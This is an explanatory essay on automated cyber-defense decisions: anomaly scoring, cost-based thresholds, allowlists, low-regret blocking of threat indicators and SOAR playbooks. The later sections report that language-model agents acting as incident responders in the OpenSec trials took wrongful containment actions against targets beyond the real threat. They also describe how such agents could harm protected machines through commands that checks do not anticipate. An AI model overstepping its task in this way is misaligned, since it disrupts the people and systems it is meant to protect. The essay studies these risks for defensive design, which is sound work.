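The OWASP Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules for web application firewalls, calculates its score by adding, whereas Cisco multiplied. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains that each matching rule adds points to the request's total rather than blocking the request itself: 5 for a critical match, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. After all the request rules have run, the firewall blocks the request if the total is at least 5. It keeps a separate total for the website's response and withholds the response if that total reaches 4.

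One critical match is enough to block a request, so adding scores matters only for weaker matches. A notice alone passes, but a notice and a warning together reach the blocking threshold of 5.

Administrators may want to reduce wrongful blocks by raising the threshold so that several rules have to match, but this can miss attacks that few rules cover. An attack's total score depends partly on how many rules have been written for its type. More than 50 rules detect SQL injection, so a real SQL injection attack can easily score 15 or 20, while a rare attack on the web protocol may match only one rule and score 5. A threshold of 10 would still catch most SQL injection but would always miss the rare attack.

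Cloudflare uses a default threshold of 40 in its version of the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), with 25 and 60 as the alternatives. Each critical match adds 5 points, so reaching 40 takes eight critical matches. The OWASP CRS project calls such high defaults an improper implementation that attacks will bypass. Cloudflare's documentation suggests that the company accepts this risk to limit false alarms, since even at 25, ordinary file uploads may trigger a block. Some of the arbitrary data in a file may happen to look like code. The OWASP CRS project recommends that sites raise the threshold only temporarily, while they fix their false alarms. That is sound advice for sites with staff to do the work, but many of Cloudflare's customers probably don't have any.

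Adding points has a basis in probability theory. The probability of an attack can be expressed as odds, so 20 attacks in 1,000,000 sessions are odds of about 1 to 50,000. Under Bayes' theorem, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears in attacks than in legitimate traffic. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a total of points would track the probability of an attack if each rule's points were proportional to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio and the rules matched independently. The Core Rule Set meets neither condition, because its four severity levels are rough judgments and dozens of its SQL rules examine the same few characters.

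*ModSec-Learn* (2024) replaced the fixed points with weights that machine-learning models learned from examples. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, this improved the detection rate by more than 45 percent over ModSecurity, the free firewall that normally runs these rules. The comparison shows that the fixed points discard a lot of useful information. At that false-alarm rate, however, a site with 1,000,000 legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them.

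The threshold also offers an alternative to detect-only mode. Many administrators start a new installation of the Core Rule Set in blocking mode with a threshold as high as 10,000, which would take 2,000 critical matches to reach, so in effect nothing gets blocked. They then lower the threshold in steps and deal with the highest-scoring legitimate requests first. An optional setting complicates this tuning by letting the firewall block a request after reading only its headers. That saves processing time, but the rules for the rest of the request never run, so fixing one false alarm can uncover others.

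### Correlating signals before acting

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security products, acts only after it has evidence from several sources. Microsoft describes three stages. The software first combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. Next it identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls. Then it contains them, for instance by cutting a device off from the network or disabling an account.

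In an example from *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024), a user clicks a link in an email, the user's device connects to an internet address, and somebody signs in to the company's systems from that same address. Clicking links and signing in from unfamiliar places are both common. But a website the user has just visited should not be signing in to the company's systems, and if it does, it has probably captured the user's login.

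Suppose again that 20 of 1,000,000 sessions are attacks, and that three signals each appear 100 times as often in attacks as in legitimate sessions. If the signals are independent, the first raises the probability of an attack to 0.2 percent, the second to 17 percent, and the third to 95 percent, even though none of the three detectors has to be especially good. If the third signal only repeats the second because two products noticed the same event, the probability stays at 17 percent. Microsoft notes that a correlated detection that uses a signal from one of its products works only for customers who have deployed that product.

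Microsoft says it maintains "a confidence level of 99% or higher" for containment actions. By confidence it means precision, the share of detections that are correct. This measure, which was 2 percent for the example detector in the first section, already accounts for the rarity of attacks. Microsoft calculates it from real customer data and separates true detections from false ones using machine learning, correlation between products, and expert review. Outsiders can't check this sorting, and it relies partly on the same methods as the detection, so an error in the correlation might cause a false detection to be counted as correct. Precision also leaves out missed attacks, so a detector that acts once a year, on the most blatant intrusion, could have a precision of 100 percent.

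Cisco uses the same number differently, as a threshold for a model's confidence score on a single connection. Its current firewall can classify encrypted connections without decrypting them and, once an administrator turns on blocking, by default blocks those it rates as malware with at least 99 percent confidence. Whether 99 percent of the blocks are correct depends on how well the scores match reality on the customer's network. A model trained on data with a much higher share of malware than the network carries would be wrong much more often.

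A case at the direct-selling company QNET shows how quickly attack disruption can work. The attacker ran code through mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program, so a rule that blocked the program would have interfered with normal use. In Microsoft's published timeline, two detection engines raised alerts, both at 9:23:20. After 102 seconds the software decided to isolate the device, and it had done so by 9:25:28. Most of those 128 seconds went into correlation and evaluation. That is slow compared with an inline device, which must decide while it holds a packet, but probably faster than any analyst could have managed. The user opened the malicious file before 9:22, according to the timeline, so the attacker had more than 128 seconds. The case may also be unrepresentative, since vendors tend to publish their successes.

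### The break-even probability

A confidence of 99 percent sounds reassuring, but whether an action needs that much depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost.

Let *p* be the probability that a detection is a real attack, *C* the cost of a wrongful action, and *L* the loss from not acting on a real attack. If the software acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so acting costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average. Not acting costs *pL* on average. Acting is cheaper when

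(1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The rule assumes that acting on a real attack has no downside, and *L* includes only the losses that the action would prevent. If an analyst would deal with the alert in half an hour anyway, *L* is the damage the attacker can do in that half hour.

Consider two responses to signs of ransomware on a company's file server. The dollar amounts are invented.

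| Action | Cost if wrongful (*C*) | Loss it would prevent (*L*) | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address for an hour | $100 | $9,900 | 1% |
| Isolate the file server | $20,000 | $80,000 | 20% |

At a probability of 5 percent, blocking the address saves an average of $400, whereas isolating the server loses an average of $15,000. A single threshold for the whole product would therefore be wrong for at least one of these actions. A 20 percent threshold would miss many worthwhile address blocks, and a 1 percent threshold would isolate the file server on weak evidence. If the company can take only one of the two actions, isolation becomes the better choice at about 22 percent.

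Blocking can make sense even when nearly every block is wrong. The example detector, whose blocks are correct about 2 percent of the time, should still block if a missed attack costs more than about 50 times as much as a wrongful block. Requiring 99 percent confidence for each action would be right only if a wrongful action cost 99 times as much as a missed attack. Microsoft's 99 percent is an average, however, so its software may well act on individual cases that are less certain. A vendor also has reasons to be stricter than the rule, because it can't know each customer's costs and customers may blame it more for isolating a healthy machine than for missing an attack.

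The rule also resolves the dispute over valuable machines. If one server is twice as important as another and both *C* and *L* double, the threshold stays the same because the 2 cancels. Requiring less evidence for the more important server makes sense only if *L* grows faster than *C*. That is plausible for Cisco's default action, which drops one packet, but much less plausible for blocking an address entirely, since a mistake could shut out a supplier or a large customer.

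*Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) describes how Microsoft Defender handles critical machines such as domain controllers, the servers that manage logins for an organization's computers. Isolating one completely could stop the business, so Defender blocks only the network functions that the attacker is using and leaves the essential ones running. This greatly reduces *C* but gives up some of *L*, and it lets the software act on weaker evidence.

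### Estimating the costs

The inequality is easy, and the difficulty lies in finding *C* and *L*. In the early 2000s Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, assigned each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost on a relative scale. These are some of their values:

| Attack | Damage cost | Response cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a machine from outside | 100 | 60 |
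| Guessing a user's password | 50 | 20 |
| Flooding a machine with traffic | 30 | 15 |
| Slowly scanning for open ports | 2 | 7 |

Their system looked up the damage cost and response cost of each attack it detected. It responded if the damage cost was at least as high as the response cost, and otherwise only logged the event. On simulated traffic from the DARPA evaluation, this made the total cost about 9 percent lower than responding to every detected attack. The whole saving came from not responding to scans, the only attacks in their table with a response cost higher than their damage cost. They also compared six detection models and found that the most accurate did not have the lowest cost. A model with an error rate of 0.122 percent had a slightly lower cost than one with an error rate of 0.085 percent, because the cost depends on which attacks a model misses.

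In Lee and colleagues' model, the importance of the target multiplies both costs, so it never changes the decision. In Cisco's formula, which came a few years later, it could change the decision a great deal. Lee and colleagues also left out *p*. They counted the cost of false alarms when they evaluated a system, but the system itself compared costs as though each detection were certain. That is tolerable for models that err once or twice in a thousand events on test data, but it would be reckless on a network where most alerts are false.

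They warned that attempts to express every cost in dollars usually mislead, and suggested working backward from decisions that people are sure about. For example, if an organization doesn't want to respond to scans, and a scan has a damage cost of 2, then the response cost for a scan must be higher, perhaps 20. This is sensible, but it means that some of the costs only record a policy that somebody had already chosen.

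*Evaluating the Impact of Automated Intrusion Response Mechanisms* (Toth and Kruegel, 2002) describes an algorithm that uses a model of which users and services on a network depend on which others. For each possible response, such as a new firewall rule, the algorithm estimates how much of the network would lose something it needs, then selects the response that does the least harm. This method can account for the harm that blocking a name server does to everyone who looks up addresses through it, which a fixed score for "block an address" would miss. Its estimates are only as accurate as the map of dependencies, and organizations often learn of a dependency when something breaks, as Burbank did with its tree application.

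More recent models modify the break-even rule according to their assumptions. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) sets the threshold by dividing the cost of acting by the expected loss, so a larger potential loss lowers it. The formula has no *C* in the denominator, which is correct if isolating a machine costs the same whether or not the attack is real. In the paper's example, the software isolates a machine once the probability of an attack reaches about 22 percent, which took 58 seconds.

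*Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) calculates a threshold for raising alerts from an assumed loss of one minute per false alert and ten minutes per missed intrusion. Those losses alone give a break-even probability of 1/11, or about 9 percent, but the paper also includes a base rate of 1 percent in its formula and gets 91 percent. The higher threshold is correct for a score that ignores how rare attacks are. However, the paper compares it with the probability of an incident given the evidence, which normally includes the base rate already. In that case the formula counts the rarity of attacks twice, and the system fails to raise alerts for many incidents that would justify one under the assumed losses.

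Defenders also have more choices than acting and ignoring. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) compares resetting a system, defending it, and waiting. Resetting is best when its cost is low, defending is best when only defending has a low cost, and waiting is best when both costs are high. Against slow attacks that do no damage until they succeed, waiting and then recovering is often the best policy if the reset is reliable.

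### Confidence and cost for an agent

Software can estimate the probability of an attack without knowing how the defender might respond, because that probability depends on the attacker. *From Reconnaissance to Response* separates this estimate from the choice of response. In its model, a more sensitive detector reaches the threshold sooner but doesn't change it. Correlation and scoring would work just as well if a language-model agent chose the response.

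A language model can also produce the score. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated three ways of using a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 cases, with a median time of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. In the second version, the software isolated anything the model called malicious with at least 0.8 confidence, closed anything the model called benign, and left the rest to a person. This approach reduced the median time to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to 6 a day, but it contained only 17 cases. Two of its 16 actions a day were wrongful.

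Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced this to 1.3 wrongful actions out of 14. About 91 percent of the actions were then correct, although the model had reported at least 95 percent confidence in each. The sample is too small to measure how overconfident the model was, but it suggests that a stricter threshold will not remove errors the model makes with high confidence, such as isolating an engineer who was working on an incident. The drop from 32 cases to 17 came partly from attacks that the model classified as benign. Closing an alert is easy to overlook as an automatic action because it interrupts nobody's work, but it needs its own threshold, since a mistake can let an intruder stay.

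*C*, the harm a mistake would do, is different because it depends on the action. A rule in version 7.2 of Cisco's sensor software could trigger any of 16 actions, from recording an alert to dropping all traffic from an address for a set time. Cisco lists them in its configuration guide, and a team could estimate *C* for all 16 in an afternoon. *L* also depends on the action, since blocking an address prevents less damage than isolating a server.

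An agent given a list of actions won't necessarily weigh their consequences. *OpenSec* (2026) tested models that were new in late 2025 as incident responders and named all the available containment tools in their instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took at least one wrongful containment action in 82.5 percent of its 40 trials, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 did so in 45 percent. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat correctly, but they also contained other things. Fewer than half of their actions followed a check of trustworthy evidence about the target. Newer models may be more careful. In these trials, higher confidence in the overall diagnosis would not have helped, because the models had already identified the real threat.

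If an agent can write its own commands, nobody can estimate *C* for each action in advance. Software could try to predict a command's effects before it runs, as Toth and Kruegel did for firewall rules, but it would need a model of everything the command might touch. A cruder approach, which does not require listing the agent's possible actions, is to assume the worst damage its permissions allow. Suppose an agent could do $1,000,000 of damage with its account, and acting would prevent an $80,000 loss. The threshold is then 93 percent, compared with 20 percent for isolating the file server to prevent the same loss. If the organization cuts the account's permissions so that the agent can do at most $20,000 of damage, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

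## Allowlists and low-regret blocking

A confidence threshold prevents automated action when the evidence is weak. Defenders can also restrict automation by target. An allowlist names targets that automation must leave alone, however strong the evidence against them. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed the low-regret method, which identifies targets that software could block by mistake without disrupting anyone.

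### How an allowlist overrides a detection

The software checks the allowlist after choosing a response and before carrying it out. Suppose a rule fires on traffic from 203.0.113.7, and the response is to block that address for a day. The software finds the address on the allowlist, because it belongs to the company's payroll provider, and cancels the block. The alert can still go to an analyst, who can call the provider.

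Most allowlist entries are things whose loss would stop people working, such as name servers, domain controllers, suppliers' addresses and the accounts that run nightly backups. It is also wise to list the emergency account that staff would use to reverse a bad automatic action. Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage*, counts search engines and popular name servers among the entries that are obvious to anyone. He suggests that organizations which share threat information within an industry also keep a common list of resources critical to their members, even if those resources are little known outside the industry.

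The security team usually edits the allowlist, but other departments know what belongs on it. If the finance office changes its payroll provider without telling the security team, automation may block the new provider because its address isn't on the list. The old provider's address also stays on the list, and if it was a rented cloud address, the cloud company may reassign it to a new customer, who could be an attacker. The missing address tends to get added because employees complain when they aren't paid, but the old one can remain for years because leaving it there breaks nothing.

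A correct entry can help an attacker too. Allowlisting a supplier's address prevents an attacker from forging it to get the supplier blocked, but it also keeps the connection open if an attacker breaks into the supplier. The more important the protected machine or account, the more an attacker gains by taking it over.

### Microsoft's exclusions

Microsoft's attack disruption contains machines and accounts once several signals point to an attack. *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how customers can allowlist user accounts, groups of devices, and IP addresses. Only someone with the role of Security Administrator or higher may do so. On the same page, Microsoft warns customers against using these exclusions at all, because they can make attack disruption less effective against sophisticated attacks.

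Microsoft's reported 99 percent precision may explain that advice, since it implies that nearly every action an exclusion cancels would have hit a real attacker. But the machines customers most want to exclude may be unusual. A server that scans the whole network for vulnerabilities every night behaves much like an intruder, so the precision for that server could be far lower.

Each part of the list has side effects that an administrator could miss:

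- **Devices.** Customers exclude a device group by setting its automation level to "No automated response", which also turns off automated investigation for the group. Microsoft advises this only for a limited number of devices. Three intermediate levels require a person's approval for some or all repairs, but attack disruption can still contain devices at those levels without approval.
- **Addresses.** An administrator can enter one address, a range or a whole subnet. The entry 10.20.0.0/16 covers 65,536 addresses. Defender contains devices that it doesn't manage by blocking their addresses, as AvivSharon describes, so a broad entry also shelters any forgotten or unmanaged machine in that range.
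- **Accounts.** Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* notes that the exclusions don't apply to responses triggered by custom detections, which are rules the customer adds. An excluded account can therefore still lose access if one of those rules disables it.

The gap for custom detections shows that an allowlist protects a target only from software that checks it. A program can also undo a block by accident. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly makes sure every current employee has a working account. If attack disruption disables an employee's stolen account, the script may turn it back on during the attack.

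Domain controllers are the hardest case for an allowlist. Cutting one off can stop everybody from logging in, so they are candidates for exclusion, but attackers want them for much the same reason. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breached a domain controller in more than 78 percent of human-operated attacks. In more than 35 percent of cases, a domain controller was the main machine spreading the ransomware.

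The same article describes an Akira ransomware attack on a manufacturer. The attacker obtained an administrator's account, connected to a domain controller, and created two more administrator accounts there. When the attacker tried to run the ransomware on the controller, Defender contained the first account, one of the new ones, and the device the attacker was connecting from. The attacker logged back in with the remaining account and began to encrypt other machines over the network. Defender then contained that account and restricted the controller, which blocked the encryption on the targeted devices that ran Microsoft's software. If the manufacturer had excluded the controller, Defender could still have contained the third account, but the attacker might have created a fourth.

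Microsoft offers partial containment, described in the previous section, as an alternative to exempting such machines. Another option is to limit each type of action to certain kinds of machine. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a blog post on a newer feature that isolates devices automatically, full isolation works only on employees' workstations. Servers and domain controllers are exempt without anyone having to list them, although milder forms of containment still apply. This kind of exemption can't go out of date as a list of names can, provided the software classifies each machine correctly.

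### Benefit and regret

An allowlist suits an organization that can name the few hundred things it cannot do without. It helps less with indicators of compromise, which are addresses, domains or file fingerprints that defenders have linked to an attack and shared. Feeds deliver many indicators with little context. Drawing on four years of APL trials, Watson (2021) reports in *Deploying Indicators of Compromise (IOCs) for Network Defense* that many security teams don't routinely use the feeds because they can't spare the staff to check them.

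Checking also takes time, and indicators go out of date quickly because attackers routinely change the servers they use to control infected machines. Once security companies recognize an indicator as malicious, their products usually start blocking it anyway. Watson concludes that a feed is most useful after one organization has been attacked and before security companies have recognized the indicator, which is also when the evidence is weakest.

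APL's solution was to stop treating certainty about the threat as a precondition for blocking. Johns Hopkins APL's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) sorts responses by benefit and by regret, meaning the disruption that the response could cause. Here are its four combinations, with some of its examples:

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| **High benefit** | Removing malware; locking an account after repeated failed logins. Products already automate this. | Dealing with a compromised website that the organization depends on; installing security patches. People should oversee the response. |
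| **Low benefit** | Blocking a suspect address that nobody in the organization has ever tried to reach; removing adware. The best place to add automation. | A disruptive response to an unconfirmed threat. Investigate first. |

"Benefit" here depends heavily on how well the defenders understand the threat. Blocking a suspect address counts as low-benefit because nobody has confirmed that the address is dangerous, although the block might prevent a disaster. In the previous section's notation, benefit is roughly *pL*, the probability of an attack times the loss that acting would prevent, and regret is *C*, the cost of a wrongful action.

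The break-even rule supports the lower left cell, because an action with a *C* close to zero is worth taking even on weak evidence. Route Fifty's *States testing automated, shared threat intelligence cut response time to minutes* (2020) reports that Watson, technical director of the APL program, once made this point to her colleague Charles Frick: "it's OK to be wrong as long as you're not sorry." If a wrongful block costs $1 and the possible loss is $10,000, blocking is worthwhile at a *p* of one in 10,000, so nobody needs a good estimate of *p*.

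In *Low-Regret Response Actions*, Watson and Hancock (2018) argue that organizations should ask when to automate an action rather than which actions to automate. They point out that companies that refuse to automate their own responses already let antivirus vendors delete files on their machines every day. The harm a block does depends on its target, so a rule that permits or forbids all blocks will be wrong for many targets.

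However, the argument assumes that the "what" is already settled. In APL's work on indicators, the action is nearly always a block, and everybody involved knows what a block does and how to remove it. Asking "when?" first would be much less useful if the response to a suspect address were to erase every machine that had contacted it.

### One indicator from arrival to block

In this method, a sharing organization first scores indicators for all its members, using public information. Each member then checks the indicators against its own network.

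Johns Hopkins APL published the tests it used for scoring. A domain registered less than 30 days ago counts as low-regret, since few organizations depend on a website that new. The software first checks an IP address against an allowlist. If the source of the report is very reliable, the rule that fired can be enough to determine the score. Otherwise, to count as low-regret, the address must be on a block list and have no more than two associated domains, because one cloud address can serve many websites and blocking it would cut off all of them. In APL's trials, about a third of incoming threat intelligence passed as low-regret within seconds.

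Now suppose that a county government receives a report about an invented domain, parcel-notice.example. Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators*, sets out what the county's SOAR software would do:

1. It applies the county's own rules for what makes an indicator suspicious and discards the report if it looks like a false positive.
2. It asks the firewall and other tools whether they already block the domain. If they do, it stops.
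3. It checks the allowlist. If the domain is on it, the software sends the case to an analyst.
4. It searches the county's logs for any past contact with the domain by any person or program. If there has been none, it blocks the domain without asking anyone.
5. If there has been contact, it consults more logs, reputation services and the county's policies. It blocks the domain if the results meet the county's threshold and otherwise refers it to an analyst.

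Frick puts the log search first because this saves money as well as time. The search uses data the county already has, whereas reputation services often limit how many lookups a customer may make. He also recommends making each block easy for staff to undo. Many organizations remove blocks automatically after 7 to 30 days, so the feed resends an indicator that turns up more than a week after it was last scored.

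Searching the logs can partly replace a manually maintained allowlist. The Burbank parks department's tree application would have been in the logs whether or not anyone remembered to list it. But the search can show only what the organization has used and still has on record. If the county keeps logs for 90 days, a website it uses one day a year has about a 75 percent chance of not appearing in them. A legitimate site that opened yesterday won't appear either, and it will also fail the test for new domains. Both tests would give much the same results for a flood-relief site that a neighboring county set up overnight as for a phishing site, and people would need the relief site immediately.

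Past contact with a domain may mean that someone needs it for work, or that an infected machine is already receiving commands from it. The method treats both cases alike at first, so the fastest path is reserved for organizations that the attacker hasn't reached, and a victim may have to wait for an analyst. APL accepts this trade-off because it frees analysts to concentrate on systems that may be compromised. An attacker could exploit it by sending the county an email that loads a picture from the domain. A single logged request, weeks before the attack, would be enough to keep the domain off the automatic path at step 4. An even easier way to avoid that path is to wait 30 days after registering the domain.

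### The pilot with US states

APL tested the method on live government networks after earlier trials with financial institutions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funded the project in 2019. The first participants were Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas, Arizona's Maricopa County, and the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), through which state and local governments exchange threat information. The pilot built a feed of scored indicators and connected it to SOAR software at the participating governments. More governments joined during the year, and StateScoop's *Automated cyberthreat intelligence pilot reduced states' response times to minutes* puts the total at 16 states, cities and large counties.

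The main result was that the time to defend against a threat fell from about three days to less than three minutes, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial*. CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response* gives approximately three minutes, measured from the first identification of an indicator to the successful block. StateScoop reports that blocks that still needed a person's approval took about eight hours.

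Software should be much faster than a person typing addresses into a firewall, so it is easy to believe that automation sped up blocking. The size of the improvement is less certain. CISA describes three days as the average time for manual blocking, while StateScoop says it often took as long as three days, which would make the typical improvement smaller. Even if the manual process had taken only three hours, three minutes would still be 60 times faster.

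APL also reported that one state blocked 270,000 attacks on the day their source was first observed, and half a million over several days. These figures are hard to interpret because APL did not define an attack. If every blocked connection counted as an attack, a single machine that retried three times a second would account for almost 260,000 attacks in a day. The timing is more informative than the total, because StateScoop reports that 56 percent of the blocked attacks came on the day the indicators first appeared, and a three-day manual process would have missed them.

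The most important finding for the low-regret argument concerns step 4. In APL's pilot work, according to Frick, up to 99 percent of the incoming indicators that weren't false positives had no record of past use in the receiving organization. In the best case, then, the software could block 990 of 1,000 such indicators at once and leave 10 for further checks. Frick gives no average or range. The figure of one third from the scoring stage is consistent with this, because the sharing organization must judge whether an indicator is safe for everyone to block without seeing its members' logs, while each member needs to know only about itself.

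### The missing count of wrongful blocks

The published accounts of the pilot contain no count of wrongful blocks. CISA says that governments can block the feed's indicators with "near certainty" that operations will not suffer, but it gives no error rate. Its page on the pilot, *State, Local, Tribal & Territorial Cyber Information Sharing Program*, lists 85 workflows, 11 papers and two videos, none described as an evaluation of errors. Frick writes that, according to the pilots' metrics, analysts' time was better spent reviewing the automation's performance than approving each indicator in advance, but he doesn't include the metrics.

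The 99 percent figure can't replace that count. It shows that the organizations had not used the blocked addresses before, but not whether anyone needed them afterwards. The participants could have found out with fairly little effort. A firewall can log each attempt to reach a blocked address, and an analyst could have checked a sample of the attempts for legitimate ones. If 3,000 randomly chosen blocks had included no wrongful ones, the rule of three would have put the error rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Counting complaints would be easier but less reliable, since many people who can't open a web page give up without complaining.

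The risk of disruption also grows with the number of blocks. Even if each block has only a one in 10,000 chance of disrupting something, an organization that makes 10,000 independent blocks has a 63 percent chance of at least one disruption. That risk may be acceptable in exchange for blocking thousands of threats early, especially if blocks expire within a month, but nobody can judge whether it is without knowing the error rate.

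The pilot's published results do not include how many infections the blocks prevented. If nobody in an organization has ever contacted an address, there is a good chance that nobody was going to, so most of the 990 blocks may have had no effect. The case for them is that they have almost no downside, so a few useful ones justify the rest.

Later experience suggests that the feeds contained enough errors to deserve attention. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* reports that subscribers grew from a few hundred to more than 7,500 after MS-ISAC redesigned its feeds in late 2020. The Center, which runs MS-ISAC, reviewed its sources in 2024 and dropped several that supplied only old or secondhand information. It says this significantly reduced false positives, but again gives no figure. The feeds now reach a smaller community, as Cybersecurity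 Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that membership fell by about 70 percent, from 18,574 organizations to 5,618, after federal funding ended in 2025.

### Protected targets and unlisted actions

An allowlist can cover many types of action with a single check before each action runs, as long as the action names the machine it applies to. The check can miss an action that harms a protected machine without naming it.

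Suppose the allowlist contains a domain controller at 10.20.0.5, and a language-model agent with a command line tells a router to discard all traffic for 10.20.0.0/24. The command doesn't contain the controller's address, so a simple comparison finds no match. Better software could detect that the range includes the controller. But the agent could also cut the controller off by disabling the network port it is plugged into, and the software would need an up-to-date map of the cabling to catch that. Deleting the controller's DNS record would require another kind of check. Somebody has to anticipate each of these methods, and an agent that composes its own commands can find one that nobody anticipated.

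Conventional products also take actions that reach many machines at once. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a large educational institution in which the intruder tried to spread ransomware through group policy, a Windows mechanism that pushes settings to many computers. Defender hardened 700 devices against the malicious policy before the ransomware went out. Microsoft's engineers designed that response in advance, so they could decide how it should treat excluded devices. If an agent edits a group policy itself, its command names only the policy, and the change applies to every machine that inherits it, including the protected ones.

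Defenders can protect a machine without predicting which commands an agent will run. They can deny the agent's account any rights over the router, network switches and group policies the machine depends on, though this also rules out some useful responses. They can also test after every change whether a domain controller, for example, still answers login requests. Such a test can detect harm from any command, but only after the harm has begun, and only if someone thought to test for that kind of harm.

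Low-regret scoring depends heavily on a known set of actions, because each type of action needs its own test, written by someone who knows what the action does. Searching the logs for past contact is a good test for blocking an address because engineers understand that a block stops future contact, and if there has never been any, there is probably little to lose. The same test can be disastrously wrong for other actions, such as deleting a backup file that nobody has opened in three years but that the organization could still need. Before disabling an account, engineers need to search for programs that run under it, including those that run only once a year.

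An agent can still use the method if its designers build the test into the tool. They could give it a "block" command that first searches the logs and fails if it finds a record of past contact with the target. As long as the agent had no other way to block traffic, the command would be about as safe as it is in a playbook, no matter how poorly the agent reasoned. A command that the agent writes itself has no such test built in. The agent could investigate the likely effects and estimate the regret, but the same model would then be proposing the action and judging whether it is harmless.

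## Playbooks with fixed actions

A "block" command that searches the logs before acting has one built-in check. A playbook can put such checks before and after every action, in an order its author fixed in advance.

### From a reported email to a closed ticket

Suppose an employee reports an email that links to a fake login page. The SOAR software opens a ticket, copies the message into it, and starts this playbook, which is invented but typical:

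| Step | Effect | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the link's domain and open the page on an isolated test machine | Reads | If it looks harmless, close the ticket. If it is malicious, go to step 2. If the result is unclear or the check fails, ask an analyst. |
| 2. Remove the message from every mailbox | Changes | Go to step 3. On failure, ask an analyst. |
| 3. Block the domain | Changes | Go to step 4. On failure, ask an analyst. |
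| 4. Search the sign-in logs for a suspicious login by anyone who received the message | Reads | If there is none, close the ticket. If it was to an ordinary employee's account, go to step 5. If it was to an administrator's account, or the search fails, ask an analyst. |
| 5. Reset the account's password | Changes | Go to step 6. On failure, ask an analyst. |
| 6. End the account's open sessions | Changes | Close the ticket. On failure, ask an analyst. |

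If one recipient typed a password into the fake page and a stranger has since used it to sign in, the software runs all six steps, writes each result into the ticket and then closes the ticket.

The software must reset the password before it ends the sessions. Otherwise, the attacker could sign in again with the stolen password between the two steps, and on some systems that new session would survive the reset. Copying the message into the ticket has to come before step 2 because step 2 deletes the evidence.

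Failures do the most harm when they happen partway through a playbook. If step 5 works and step 6 doesn't, the employee can't log in, but the attacker can still use the open session. The analyst who takes over needs to know which steps ran. Worse, a step can fail without anyone noticing. If the sign-in log vendor renames a field, for example, the search in step 4 could return an empty list instead of an error. The playbook would then treat the empty list as a sign that nothing is wrong and close the ticket.

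The playbook also cannot correct a bad verdict. If the reputation service wrongly lists the payroll provider's domain as malicious, the software runs without error as it removes everyone's payslip notice and blocks the provider.

### Reading and changing

Steps 1 and 4 collect information, and the other four intervene. In *IC-SECURE*, Kremer, Wudali and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction between investigative playbooks, which gather context about an alert, and response playbooks, which act on it. They consider rigid playbooks more acceptable for investigation, where the steps rarely need to change, than for response, where new threats may call for new steps.

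The distinction is useful because a mistaken lookup usually wastes only a little time. A cautious organization can let steps 1 and 4 run unattended for months before it trusts the software with the rest. But steps classed as reads can still have side effects. Opening a link can alert the attacker to the investigation, or use up the link if it works only once. Sending a suspicious attachment to an outside scanning service may disclose a confidential contract. An investigative step can also close a ticket, which leaves an intruder in place if the conclusion was wrong.

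### OpenC2's twenty actions

Security products from different vendors accept commands in different formats. A committee at the standards organization OASIS developed Open Command and Control (OpenC2) as a common language for these commands. An OpenC2 command combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with a particular laptop or "deny" with a range of addresses. It can also specify when the action should start and how long it should last.

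Version 1.0, which OASIS published in November 2019, has exactly 20 actions. The grouping here is not part of the standard:

| Purpose | Actions |
|---|---|
| Gather information | scan, locate, query, investigate, detonate |
| Restrict or permit | deny, contain, allow, redirect |
| Start or stop | start, stop, restart, cancel |
| Change or repair | set, update, create, delete, copy, restore, remediate |

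"Detonate" means running a suspicious file or link in an isolated environment to see what it does. The official action numbers go up to 32 with gaps, probably because the committee moved some actions to a reserved list in 2018.

OASIS forbids adding actions but allows adding targets. The standard defines 18 kinds of target, including files, devices and domain names, and a firewall maker can add "rule number" as another. OASIS's May 2024 draft of version 2.0 keeps the same 20 actions and the ban on adding others.

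The 20 actions and 18 targets make 360 pairs, but most are pointless, such as detonating an email address. A profile for each kind of device specifies which pairs apply to it. One example device in version 1.0 supports seven pairs. It can allow or deny traffic for a range of IPv6 addresses or for a particular connection, report its features, delete a numbered rule, and update itself from a file. Every OpenC2 device must answer a request for its features, and the answer can include its supported pairs, so software can get the list before sending any command that changes something.

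OpenC2 is only partly enumerable because some verbs on its fixed list are vague. OASIS defines "remediate" as telling the recipient to eliminate a vulnerability or attack point, which leaves the method open. "Set" covers changing any value, configuration or state. Six of the pairs on the device with seven are easy to understand, but the one that uses "update" should worry a reviewer, because it can install new software or a new configuration and its effect depends on what is in the file.

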